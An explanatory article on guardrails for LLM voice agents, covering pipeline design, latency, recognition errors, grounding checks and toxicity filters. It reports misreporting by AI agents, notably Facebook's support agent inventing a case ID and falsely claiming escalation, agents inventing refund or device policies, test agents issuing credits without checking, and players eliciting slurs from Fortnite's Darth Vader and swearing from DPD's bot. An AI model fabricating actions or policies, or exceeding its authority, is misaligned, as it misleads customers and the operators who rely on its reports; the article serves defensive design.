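# Guardrails for LLM voice agents: how spoken customer conversations are kept within policy

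## How a voice agent works and where its behaviour can be checked

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation using a large language model, a program that generates text (or, in newer systems, sound) by continuing whatever it receives. Companies use voice agents to answer customer-service lines, take food orders and book appointments, and most of these agents can also take actions such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. The agent must follow company policy, a set of written rules on matters such as whom to verify, what to offer and when to refuse. Guardrails are the instructions, checks and limits meant to keep the agent's words and actions within those rules. An old-fashioned phone menu needs few guardrails because it only plays recorded sentences, but a language model composes each sentence afresh and can promise something nobody at the company approved.

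Suppose a customer calls an online shoe shop to ask for a refund on a pair of $120 boots that arrived 38 days ago. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery and store credit up to day 60, and leaves exceptions to a supervisor. Its voice agent must match an order number and an email address before discussing any order. Under this policy, the agent should check her identity, politely refuse the refund, offer $120 in store credit and, if she objects, transfer her to a supervisor.

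### From the caller's voice to the reply

The customer says she wants to return some boots from order D4150 and knows she is a bit late. If the voice agent is a cascade, meaning it is built from separate parts, a turn detector first judges that she has finished speaking. Speech recognition then converts the sound to text. The language model receives that text, the conversation so far, a list of the tools it may use and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions on who the agent is, what the refund rules are and how to speak.

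From all this the model generates either words to say or a tool call, which is a structured request to other software. Here it first asks for her email address, then produces something like `find_order(number="D4150", email=...)`. The request does nothing until the shop's own software runs it, and the software can refuse. In this case it runs the request and sends back the delivery date. The model then writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud.

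Other designs merge some of these parts, which changes what a checker can read. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) distinguishes three architectures. In a cascade, the language model works only with text, so its input and its reply both exist as text before the caller hears anything. A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio with no separate text step, though it may emit text to make tool calls. It keeps the tone and hesitation that a transcript loses. A hybrid pairs a model that takes in audio directly with a separate synthesiser, so its reply exists as text before it is spoken, but there is no written record of the model's audio input.

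Providers partly fill these gaps with transcripts made alongside the conversation, but these are a weaker basis for a check than a cascade's text. A guardrail that checks the caller's words this way relies on a transcript from a separate program. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Building Voice Agents*, the transcript of the caller's latest words can arrive after the model has begun its reply, and it only roughly indicates what the model understood.

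GPT-Live, OpenAI's current voice system, does not fit neatly into the three types. One model listens and speaks at the same time, while a separate backend model looks things up and uses tools. OpenAI advises developers to keep detailed business rules in the backend, where requests and results are written as text. OpenAI's *Voice agents* still directs developers to the cascade, which it calls a "chained voice pipeline", if they want to run policy checks between the stages.

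### Turns, interruptions and waiting

People leave very little silence between turns. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) gives average gaps for ten languages, all below half a second. One Dutch average is negative, meaning speakers tended to start before the other person had stopped. A later review, *Human turn-taking development* (2025), puts the typical gap at around 200 milliseconds.

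Voice agents are much slower. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compares how three agents that negotiated freight rates responded to the same recorded lines. One was GPT-Live, and the other two were cascades built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The median wait for a substantive answer was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, with no telephone network involved. A tool call added about a second.

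The rest of the wait comes from transmission, turn detection, speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis, the stages that *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) lists. Turn detection is difficult because a detector that reacts to a short silence cuts callers off while they look for an order number, and one that waits longer delays every reply. In 31% of responses, the detector in the LiveKit cascade wrongly treated the speaker as unfinished and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds.

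In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to animated characters in virtual reality that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. They concluded that the experience worsens beyond four seconds. Fillers such as "Hmm, let's see" made the two longer waits feel shorter, but didn't significantly improve people's opinion of the agent in other respects. Four seconds is only a rough limit for phone calls, because the study tried just three delays and its characters could use gestures, which a phone agent cannot. By that measure, a typical turn in the freight test had between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds to spare, and the slowest 5% of turns already exceeded the limit. A two-second policy check would hardly matter in a text chat, but it would push most of these turns past four seconds.

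Callers also talk over the agent, sometimes to stop it but often only to show that they are listening, with an "uh-huh" or "ok". On their default settings, both cascades stopped at nearly every such murmur, and Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the agent sometimes took one as agreement to a deal. In one call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent had got as far as "I can raise the offer to sixteen" when an "ok" interrupted it, and it recorded an agreement at 16,500. Its log contained the whole intended message, including a closing question that never played, so the "ok" looked like an answer to that question. This happened in 3 of 15 calls with one cascade, 2 of 15 with the other and none with GPT-Live. These counts are small and come from one recorded speaker, but the fault matters for any rule that requires the customer's consent first. In the refund call, an "ok" halfway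 through the offer of store credit could count as acceptance. OpenAI's developer kit offers a partial remedy. According to OpenAI, after an interruption the kit can cut the stored reply back to the part the caller heard.

### Misheard names and numbers

If the recogniser writes "B4150" for D4150, the guardrail works as written but on the wrong value. The identity check then fails an honest customer or, worse, the agent opens somebody else's order.

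Such slips are common even where transcripts read well. In the freight test, the two cascades got 5% to 6% of words wrong but about 13% of amounts of money, while GPT-Live got 1.5% and 3% wrong. When the speaker corrected himself from eighteen thousand to eighteen thousand five hundred, the cascades' recogniser usually dropped the "five hundred", and the language model continued with the wrong sum. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recognition systems on English workplace dictation. The systems recovered numbers, dates and amounts 94% of the time, better than in the freight test, which used telephone-quality audio. The median system recovered only 63% of email addresses and 55% of postal addresses. The system with the fewest wrong words overall ranked twelfth at recovering exact values, so a low general error rate is poor evidence that an agent can record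 an order number correctly.

In principle, misheard details can be corrected during a conversation. Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, tested four voice-agent configurations on 200 short calls in which a cooperative simulated caller supplied missing details and spelled them on request. A text agent completed every task. The voice agents got the details exactly right in only 14% to 41% of tasks when success was required on an ordinary line, a noisy line and a line with interruptions. The success rate was 47% for phone numbers and 8% for email addresses, so the shoe shop's verification rule is a poor choice for phone calls. A stricter prompt that required spelling, reading back and confirming details raised the overall range from 14–41% to 37–54%, but lengthened each call by 21 to 28 seconds.

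### Four kinds of rule

The rules in a company's policy govern different things, and a check that suits one kind can be blind to another.

Rules about language forbid slurs, threats and insults. A program can often detect a breach from the words alone, without information about the company's products or refunds, so a general-purpose classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) can do much of the checking.

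Rules about facts forbid the agent from making up information. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that refunds are available for 60 days, the sentence is still polite and on topic, so a checker has to compare it with the refund policy or the order record to catch the error. Tying replies to approved documents or records in this way is called grounding.

Procedure concerns the order of events. "I've refunded your $120" may be polite and true but still breach policy, because nobody verified the caller or because the boots arrived 38 days ago, too late for a refund. The sentence alone doesn't reveal the breach, so the check has to examine what has already happened in the call before the agent issues the refund.

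Scope rules limit the subjects an agent may discuss. The customer might ask whether consumer law entitles her to a refund regardless of the shop's policy, and the shop may not want a machine to answer, even correctly. *Build a voice agent that won't go off script* (Campbell, 2026), a guide published by LiveKit, recommends that agents give only general information on medical, legal and financial topics and suggest consulting a professional. A scope check therefore classifies the topic of the request and the reply, regardless of whether either is true.

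### Where a check can sit

A developer can place checks at six points: the caller's input, the model's instructions, the tool call, the reply before the caller hears it, the review after the call, and the hand-off to a person.

A check on the caller's input looks for abuse, off-topic requests and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its instructions. *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents*, a post by Uniphore, which sells such systems, describes running this check while the language model works, and holding back only the model's actions and speech until the result arrives. Small classifiers take 40 to 50 milliseconds, while a large language model takes 600 or more for the same check. Uniphore would tune these checks to miss as little as possible, reasoning that a false block (stopping something that was allowed) leads only to a clarifying question. That seems optimistic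 for phone calls, where an annoyed customer with a legitimate complaint may be asked to clarify repeatedly.

Putting a rule in the model's instructions takes the least work, but rules there are also the easiest to get around. Campbell suggests a system prompt that tells the agent who it is, what it can help with and where to send everything else, because an agent with nowhere to send an odd request will improvise. He also warns that a language model cannot reliably tell its trusted instructions from a caller's hostile ones, so stating the 30-day limit in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

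Ordinary program code can check the agent's behaviour at the tool call. The shop's refund software can refuse any request that lacks a verified identity or concerns an order delivered more than 30 days ago, no matter what anyone said on the phone. Uniphore says it takes under a millisecond to check that a tool exists, that its inputs have the right form and that the call has reached the right stage. Confirming that the customer gave a particular value may need another language model and hundreds of milliseconds. Code can also catch some mishearings. In Campbell's example, it checks a card number using the number's built-in checksum, and the agent asks again if a digit seems wrong.

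A check at this point cannot control what the agent says aloud. In the freight test, a tool checked every price against a ceiling of 21,000 pesos, but GPT-Live once tried amounts that the tool rejected and then offered 24,000 aloud. OpenAI therefore tells developers to have the voice model wait for the backend's result before stating a price or confirming an action.

The last place to check is the reply itself, where speech differs most from chat. A chat service can delete a bad message or post a correction beneath it. On a call, OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* notes, a corrective instruction cannot retract audio the caller has already heard. Uniphore estimates that holding back the whole reply until a check clears it would add one to three seconds, so live systems often check the reply in pieces while the agent is talking. When the exact words matter, as in a notice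 that the shop records its calls, OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* recommends playing a verified recording instead of having the model speak, because the model may paraphrase.

Review after the call comes too late for the customer on the line, but it has no time limit and covers the whole conversation. A second language model can grade transcripts for unsafe or off-topic turns. Campbell uses those grades as a reason to look more closely, and in testing also compares the final state of the database with the one the scenario should have produced. For the refund call, this is a simple check of whether the customer has $120 in credit and no refund. Reviewers also need the audio, because OpenAI's developer kit may not produce a final transcript of a reply that the caller interrupted.

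Finally, the agent can pass the caller to a person. The shop's policy requires this for exceptions, and other guardrails depend on it because a caller needs another way to get help when a check blocks an action. Campbell's hotel receptionist, a demonstration agent, stops trying to verify a caller after three failed attempts, apologises and leaves a request for a manager to follow up. Under that rule, a customer whose email address the agent keeps mishearing would get no refund or credit on that call and would have to wait for a follow-up call.

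## Air Canada's chatbot and the problem of invented policy

The best-known dispute over an agent that misstated company policy began in a website chat. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced "bereavement" fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about these fares. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which excluded claims made after the trip.

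Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for CA$794.98 and CA$845.38, and applied for the lower fare on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada did not give a refund, and Moffatt claimed CA$880 at the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

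Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, and that the contract terms in its tariff protected it. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

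Rivers found all five. The duty came from the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. The negligence lay in failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and the link did not cure it, because Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the website. On 14 February 2024 he awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (Two of the decision's additions are each out by $10. On its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

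Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted contract term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never filed the relevant part of its tariff. Air Canada also did not disclose how its chatbot worked. The chat took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and an employee may have written the wrong sentence into a script. People nevertheless often cite the case as a hallucination, meaning a fluent falsehood from a language model. Rivers applied the same standard to a chatbot as to a static page, so the cause of the error did not affect the outcome.

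A phone caller would have been worse off than Moffatt in two ways. A spoken answer can't include a hyperlink to the real policy, as the chatbot's answer did. A caller also usually depends on the company's own recording to prove what was said, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot.

### Cursor, Who Gives A Crap and Facebook

In a case from April 2025, it is clearer that an AI system invented the policy. Users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support, and an email from "Sam" described the restriction to "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI bot, that the rule did not exist and that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, corrected the answer on Reddit. According to eWeek, a security update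 had caused the logouts. The company refunded affected users and now labels AI-written support replies.

In July 2026 the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed subscribers about a price rise of "a few dollars". Because of a typo, one customer's email said the subscription would change from 48 rolls for $66 to 24 rolls for $69.50, when the new price was for the same 48 rolls. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* reports that when the customer questioned this, the company's AI agent apologised for "unclear messaging" and confirmed that the subscription would "indeed" change to 24 rolls. That would have more than doubled the price per roll, whereas the true rise was about 5%. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) credits the news site SmartCompany with the first report. The company shut the agent down, sent the customer a correction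 and said it had fixed the root cause, though neither CXM nor Mitchell explains what that was.

Facebook's support agent made a false statement about its own actions. Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video creator in Washington State, spent days trying to change his page name and asked for a person. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported in April 2026 that the agent told him it was escalating the request and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had created a ticket just to satisfy him, it answered, "Yeah, kinda. I generated a fake Case ID". This admission may be unreliable, because a model inclined to agree with its user may also agree with an accusation. Still, no human agent resolved the problem until about a month after it began, while the station was interviewing him. Meta, Facebook's owner, did not answer the station's three requests for comment, and Fisk Bennett complained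 to the state's attorney general.

### Why a model states a rule that does not exist

A language model first learns by fitting a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. It can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that facts that follow no pattern lead to errors even if the training text contains no mistakes.

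Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting a half-and-half mix of true and false ones. Let err be the share of a model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") the share of statements it would sort wrongly. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-sounding statements that are valid and false, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which is normally small after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the model has nothing to go on, it sorts valid statements from false ones about as well as chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and the lower limit on the rate of false output approaches 100%. For facts that the training text does contain, the expected error rate is at least the share that appear exactly once. If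 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A refund deadline, like a birthday, can't be inferred from other examples. A model can learn from thousands of published policies that refunds tend to involve a form and a limit of 30, 60 or 90 days, but not which limit a particular shop uses, and the shop's internal rules may never have appeared in its training text. Without the shop's actual rule, the model produces a typical one. The false Cursor rule was believable because many subscriptions do restrict devices.

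Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, often teaches it to guess instead, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored so that admitting uncertainty is no longer penalized.

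Human ratings add a second pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer answers that agree with them. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, gave KIRO 7 the same explanation for the fake ticket, saying that if a made-up number satisfies the user, it succeeds by the measure the model was optimising. This explanation fits Facebook's agent well, but it fits Who Gives A Crap's less certainly, because that agent may have trusted an email that really came from the company.

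### Grounding an answer, step by step

With grounding, the model does not have to recall the rule, because the developer's software gives it the approved text. The software searches the company's documents for relevant passages, either by matching words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In the bereavement case, the search should return the section on when a customer must apply. The software then gives the model those passages, the question, and an instruction to answer only from the passages.

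Because the model can ignore or misread that instruction, a separate checker compares each claim in the draft reply with the passages. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives the full instructions for one such checker, itself a language model. The checker may use only the supplied passages, not general knowledge. It marks a claim as supported only if the passages establish all of it, and as refuted if they contradict any part. It also treats the passages as untrusted, so that a command hidden in a document cannot steer it. To reduce the effect of chance, the same model can judge the claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take a vote.

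The Air Canada chatbot's reply shows why the checker needs to split sentences into separate claims. "Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the family" would pass a check against the airline's own page, but "You can apply if you have already travelled" would fail. A checker that tested only whether the reply was on the same subject as the page would have passed both.

If a claim fails a check, the agent should not say it. It can decline to answer, hand the caller to a person, or give a fixed answer that someone at the company has approved, such as "You need to apply for a bereavement fare before you fly." For the few questions where a mistake is expensive, a fixed answer is the safest choice because the model doesn't write any of it.

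To verify a sentence like "I've escalated your request", the checker has to look at the log of tool calls, not policy documents, because whether the sentence is true depends on what the agent has done. A simple rule in code would have caught Facebook's fake ticket by blocking any case number that the ticketing software did not return. The customer would still have needed a way to reach a person, and according to Mitchell the agent could not transfer him to one.

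### How accurate the checks are

Giving a model the right text reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard that tests how accurately models summarise a document they are given. It is run by Vectara, a company that sells tools against hallucination. In October 2026, the latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. The rate on a phone line may well be lower, because a one-sentence answer about refunds contains fewer claims than a summary, but these rates are too high for a company to skip the separate check.

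The checkers make mistakes too. *HalluGuard* (2025) compares several by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50%. The paper's own small model scored 75.7%, the specialised MiniCheck-7B 77.4% and the much larger GPT-4o 75.9%. Those models are more than a year old.

Numbers matter most in refund and price rules. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell if figures in papers written by AI agents came from the stated source. The model was right about 89% of the claims it accepted, but it also accepted 36% of the claims that did not trace to their source, most of which attributed a figure to the wrong place. Requiring a second, rule-based program to agree raised the 89% to 98%, but only 54% of the sound claims then passed. On a customer line, a similar setting would send nearly half of the correct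 answers to a fixed reply or a person.

The shoe shop's policy could lead to the same mistake. It gives 60 days as the limit for store credit, so the false statement "refunds are available for 60 days" uses only words and figures found in the approved text. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that between 51% and 57% of the values that models invented in tool calls also appeared somewhere in the conversation, so a program searching for matching text would often accept them.

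A hallucination check can also block sentences that are fine. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested three detectors on a chatbot for legal questions. The two older ones caught 97% and 98% of hallucinations, but only 31% and 28% of their alarms were correct. They had been built for single questions and answers, and they flagged the chatbot's suggestions, its questions to the user and its common-sense remarks. The HalluDetect detector filters out such sentences first. Its better version caught 94% of hallucinations, but almost half of its alarms were still false. Voice agents often say things like "Would you like me to check that?", so a developer should exempt such sentences from the check before relying on its blocks.

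Rewriting a faulty answer instead of blocking it has a similar weakness. The repair system in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduced hallucination, but it also edited 83.5% of the answers that had no errors. Deleting text scored best of the three methods tested, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to be wrong. An agent that refused every question would get a perfect score on that measure, so a company needs to count the callers who got a useful answer as well as those who got a false one.

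### Where grounded answers still go wrong

All of these checks assume that the approved text is right. In early 2026, an agent at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, quoted wrong prices. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) explains that this can happen when an agent is only weakly connected to live price data. At Who Gives A Crap, the faulty text was the company's own email, so a checker that compared the agent's reply with that email would have found every word supported. The developer has to decide in advance which source takes precedence, and for a price it should be the billing record, even if an email to the customer says otherwise. CXM suggests that when a customer disputes a stated fact, the agent should look it up again in the source system, and hand over to a person if it can't.

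A model can also have the right documents and misapply them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank with 698 documents on its products and internal procedures. The agent must serve a simulated customer and leave the bank's database in the correct state. Each task required an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the best model completed 25.5% of tasks. When agents were given exactly the documents each task required, the best result was only 39.7%, so finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty.

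In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another, agents recommended a savings account with a promotional bonus over one with a higher ordinary rate.

Scores have since improved. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company behind the test, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and by the start of December Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. The test conditions differ somewhat, and these tasks are much harder than reading out a refund rule, but the leading model still fails about half of them. When GPT-5.5 attempted each task four times, it succeeded every time on only 20.6% of them.

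Shi and colleagues got their best average results by letting models explore the documents with command-line tools, but this more thorough search added a median of 6.6 seconds per turn compared with search by embeddings. That delay alone exceeds the roughly four seconds that people tolerate in a spoken conversation. Sierra found that the strongest agents search again whenever the customer brings up something new, so callers would face such delays repeatedly.

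The hardest error to catch is a real policy applied to the wrong customer. In the bank test, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and answered only for those. Other agents took a customer's word that the bank had approved all their disputes and issued the credits without checking. The rules the agents relied on can all be genuine, so a checker that uses only policy documents won't find the error. It also needs the customer's record, and for anything that moves money, the check should be on the action itself.

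Some companies try to rule out such errors with formal logic. A language model translates the written policy into logical formulas, and a program then tests whether a statement follows from them. *VERAFI* (2025) names Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks as a commercial version. The logic step is exact, but *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) points out that a statement can follow from true premises and still lead people to a false conclusion. Suppose the customer whose boots arrived 38 days ago asks for her money back and the agent replies, "We give refunds within 30 days of delivery, and I can start a return for you now." Both halves may be true, since she can return the boots for store credit, but she will reasonably expect a refund. Chan and colleagues propose having a language model flag what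 a listener is likely to infer from the approved sentence. The agent would then have to add that her boots were delivered too long ago for a refund.

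## Fortnite's Darth Vader and the filtering of toxic speech

In May 2025, players of the online game *Fortnite* showed that a filter can miss a lot of abusive language when a character speaks its lines aloud, even though such language should be easier to catch than an invented refund rule.

On 16 May, Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, added a version of the Star Wars villain Darth Vader that players could talk to by microphone. According to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the lines and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 voiced them. The voice imitated James Earl Jones, who originally voiced Vader and had died the year before. Each reply was generated as text before it was spoken, so a filter could in principle check all of it before players heard it.

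According to the timeline in PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which a streamer swore while asking Vader about food, and the character repeated the swear word and added, "such vulgarity does not become you". A clip of a homophobic slur followed forty minutes later. At 11:19, Epic announced a hotfix, a small urgent update. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) quotes Epic as saying it made the fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. Kotaku reported that players still got Vader to say slurs after Epic had dealt with the swear words.

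The players needed no technical skill. They swore and let the character answer, asked innocent-sounding questions whose natural answer was an offensive word, or brought up names that sound rude when spoken.

Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes Epic's defences. Gemini has adjustable safety settings, and Epic said its team had added "system instructions and filters" to stop replies that broke its community rules or might harm players. An offensive reply therefore had to get past all three. Epic also made Vader leave any player who repeatedly tried to provoke a violation, and children needed a parent's consent to talk to him. Players could report what he said, but The Walt Disney Company, which owns Star Wars, said that Epic stored neither audio nor transcripts. That protects children's privacy, but it would have left Epic relying on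 reports and public clips to find other bad replies.

Since 30 July 2026, outside developers have been able to publish *Fortnite* games with their own AI-voiced characters, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026).

### What each layer does and what gets past it

Gemini's safety settings use a classifier that scores text in several categories, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks text. Google's *Safety settings* currently lists harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Ordinary swearing isn't a category, so a line that repeats a swear word to disapprove of it could pass at any setting. The filters block text according to how likely it is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be, so in Google's example "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up".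 From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the filters are off unless the developer turns them on.

According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked reply comes back empty, so the caller hears silence unless the developer has a substitute sentence ready. Google also doesn't update the filter for a model it has already released, so developers have to handle new slang in some other layer.

The system prompt acts earlier, on what the model writes. According to a well-known *Fortnite* leaker cited by GamesRadar+, Vader's instructions included "never say or repeat any offensive word". If that is accurate, the character broke the rule in the same sentence that scolded the player. The lapse is understandable because stern characters in books and films often quote a word when they object to it, and the model was continuing that kind of scene.

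The delivery company DPD had found the same weakness in its chatbot sixteen months earlier. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the chatbot to find a package or connect him to a person, so he began asking it for other things. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that the bot told Beauchamp its rules did not allow swearing, then swore when he asked it to. It also wrote a poem about its own uselessness and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Any list of swear words would have caught the swearing, but the poem contains no offensive words, so blocking it would have required a rule against criticizing the company.

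The last layer checks the finished reply. In its statements that day, Epic did not say how its filters worked or which layer had failed. The swear word in the first clip ended in "-ing", and plausibly got through because a filter that looks for exact words misses any form that isn't on its list. Adding the missing form takes minutes, which would fit Epic's quick repair, but the filter would still miss other unlisted words.

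### Why written text is a poor guide to speech

A text filter checks spelling, so it can miss names that look ordinary in writing but sound obscene when a synthesiser reads them aloud. PC Gamer reports that one of the oldest jokes of this kind worked on Fortnite's Darth Vader.

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in Chinese, where people disguise insults online by replacing characters with others that sound alike. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) swapped offensive words for homophones or emoji, and every model tested detected less of the offensive content. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) collected real posts that used near-homophones. Advanced language models performed poorly on them, and prompting the models to reason step by step could make them worse, but giving them the pronunciation in Roman letters helped. A developer could do something similar for a voice agent by converting each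 draft reply to its sounds before checking it. Voice agents need this check more than websites do because they say the disguised word aloud, whereas a website's reader has to sound it out.

A customer-service agent has to read details back to the caller, so it can't follow a rule never to repeat what the caller says. Some surnames and email addresses contain rude words, and if a filter blocks the read-back, the agent can't confirm who the caller is.

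Some insults contain no word that belongs on a blocklist, such as "Your performance thus far suggests you are adopted," one of the lines Kotaku collected. *ToxicTone* (2025), which built a collection of Mandarin recordings, notes that this kind of implied abuse is common in speech and that word-list detectors struggle with it.

Tone can also make a polite sentence hostile. A transcript of "Well done, sir" doesn't show whether the agent was being sarcastic, and *Beyond Content* (2026) cites earlier findings that text alone isn't enough to detect a speaker's intent. This matters more for a speech-to-speech agent, which produces its own intonation, than for Vader, whose words came from a text model.

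### From word lists to trained classifiers

Word lists are still used because they are fast, need little computing power and are easy to inspect. But a list that searches for swear words inside longer words will stop an agent from naming the English town of Scunthorpe, and one that matches only whole words will miss a swear word with an extra syllable.

A trained classifier learns instead from thousands of examples that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It gives each new sentence a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system acts. Because it takes in the whole sentence, it can catch an insult that contains no swear word, provided its training examples included something similar. Google's Perspective API is perhaps the best-known classifier of this kind. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026,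 with no direct help for users who need to move to something else.

Large services often combine a small classifier with a language model. In a talk published by InfoQ, an engineer describes how the delivery company DoorDash moderates messages this way. The small classifier immediately passes messages it judges safe and sends the rest to a language model, which scores them on several scales. The engineer recommends scores over a yes-or-no answer because they allow a graded response, such as a warning for mild abuse and a block for a threat. This arrangement saves money and time, but an insult that the small classifier passes never reaches the language model.

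Even a perfect toxicity classifier would not have blocked DPD's poem. It would also treat anatomical words the same way whether a medical receptionist or anybody else used them, although one company may need words that another forbids.

### Filters that read a company's own rules

A newer kind of filter takes both the conversation and the company's written rules as input, and checks whether the agent has broken any of them. The company can change what the filter blocks by editing the rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the first open models designed for this.

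DynaGuard's training data began with about 500 handwritten rules. Language models expanded these to 5,000, which were then combined and paraphrased into 40,000 different policies. One rule reads, "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days." For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation in which an agent talking to a customer either followed all the rules or broke one. GPT-4o then labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models judge best that way. DynaGuard has to learn the harder task of judging all the rules together. Its training also included 40,000 examples from ordinary safety datasets.

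The test, called DynaBench, has 543 examples built with closer human supervision. None of its rules appear in the training data, and the typical policy has ten. Scores are given as F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Hoover and colleagues compared DynaGuard with the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini and with guard models trained on fixed categories of harm, such as Meta's LlamaGuard3 and the research model WildGuard.

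| Filter | Average F1 on six ordinary safety tests | F1 on company rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1% | 73.1% |

The fixed-category models work well on the categories they were built for but are nearly useless on company rules. DynaGuard does well on both, but 73.1% is still modest. A filter with 73.1% precision and recall would miss more than a quarter of violations, and more than a quarter of its alarms would be false. DynaGuard also has no access to the customer's record, so it can't check the date of an order.

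A smaller model trained only on ordinary safety examples scored 79.6% on WildGuard's test and 33.3% on DynaBench. When trained only on company rules, it scored 68.0% and 75.4%. A customer line needs a filter that can both enforce company rules and recognise abuse, but training one only on the company's own policy may make it worse at recognising abuse.

DynaGuard can explain which rule a reply broke, and the agent can use the explanation to try again. When the small model Ministral-8B was given these explanations on an instruction-following test, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. The second attempt makes the caller wait longer on a phone call.

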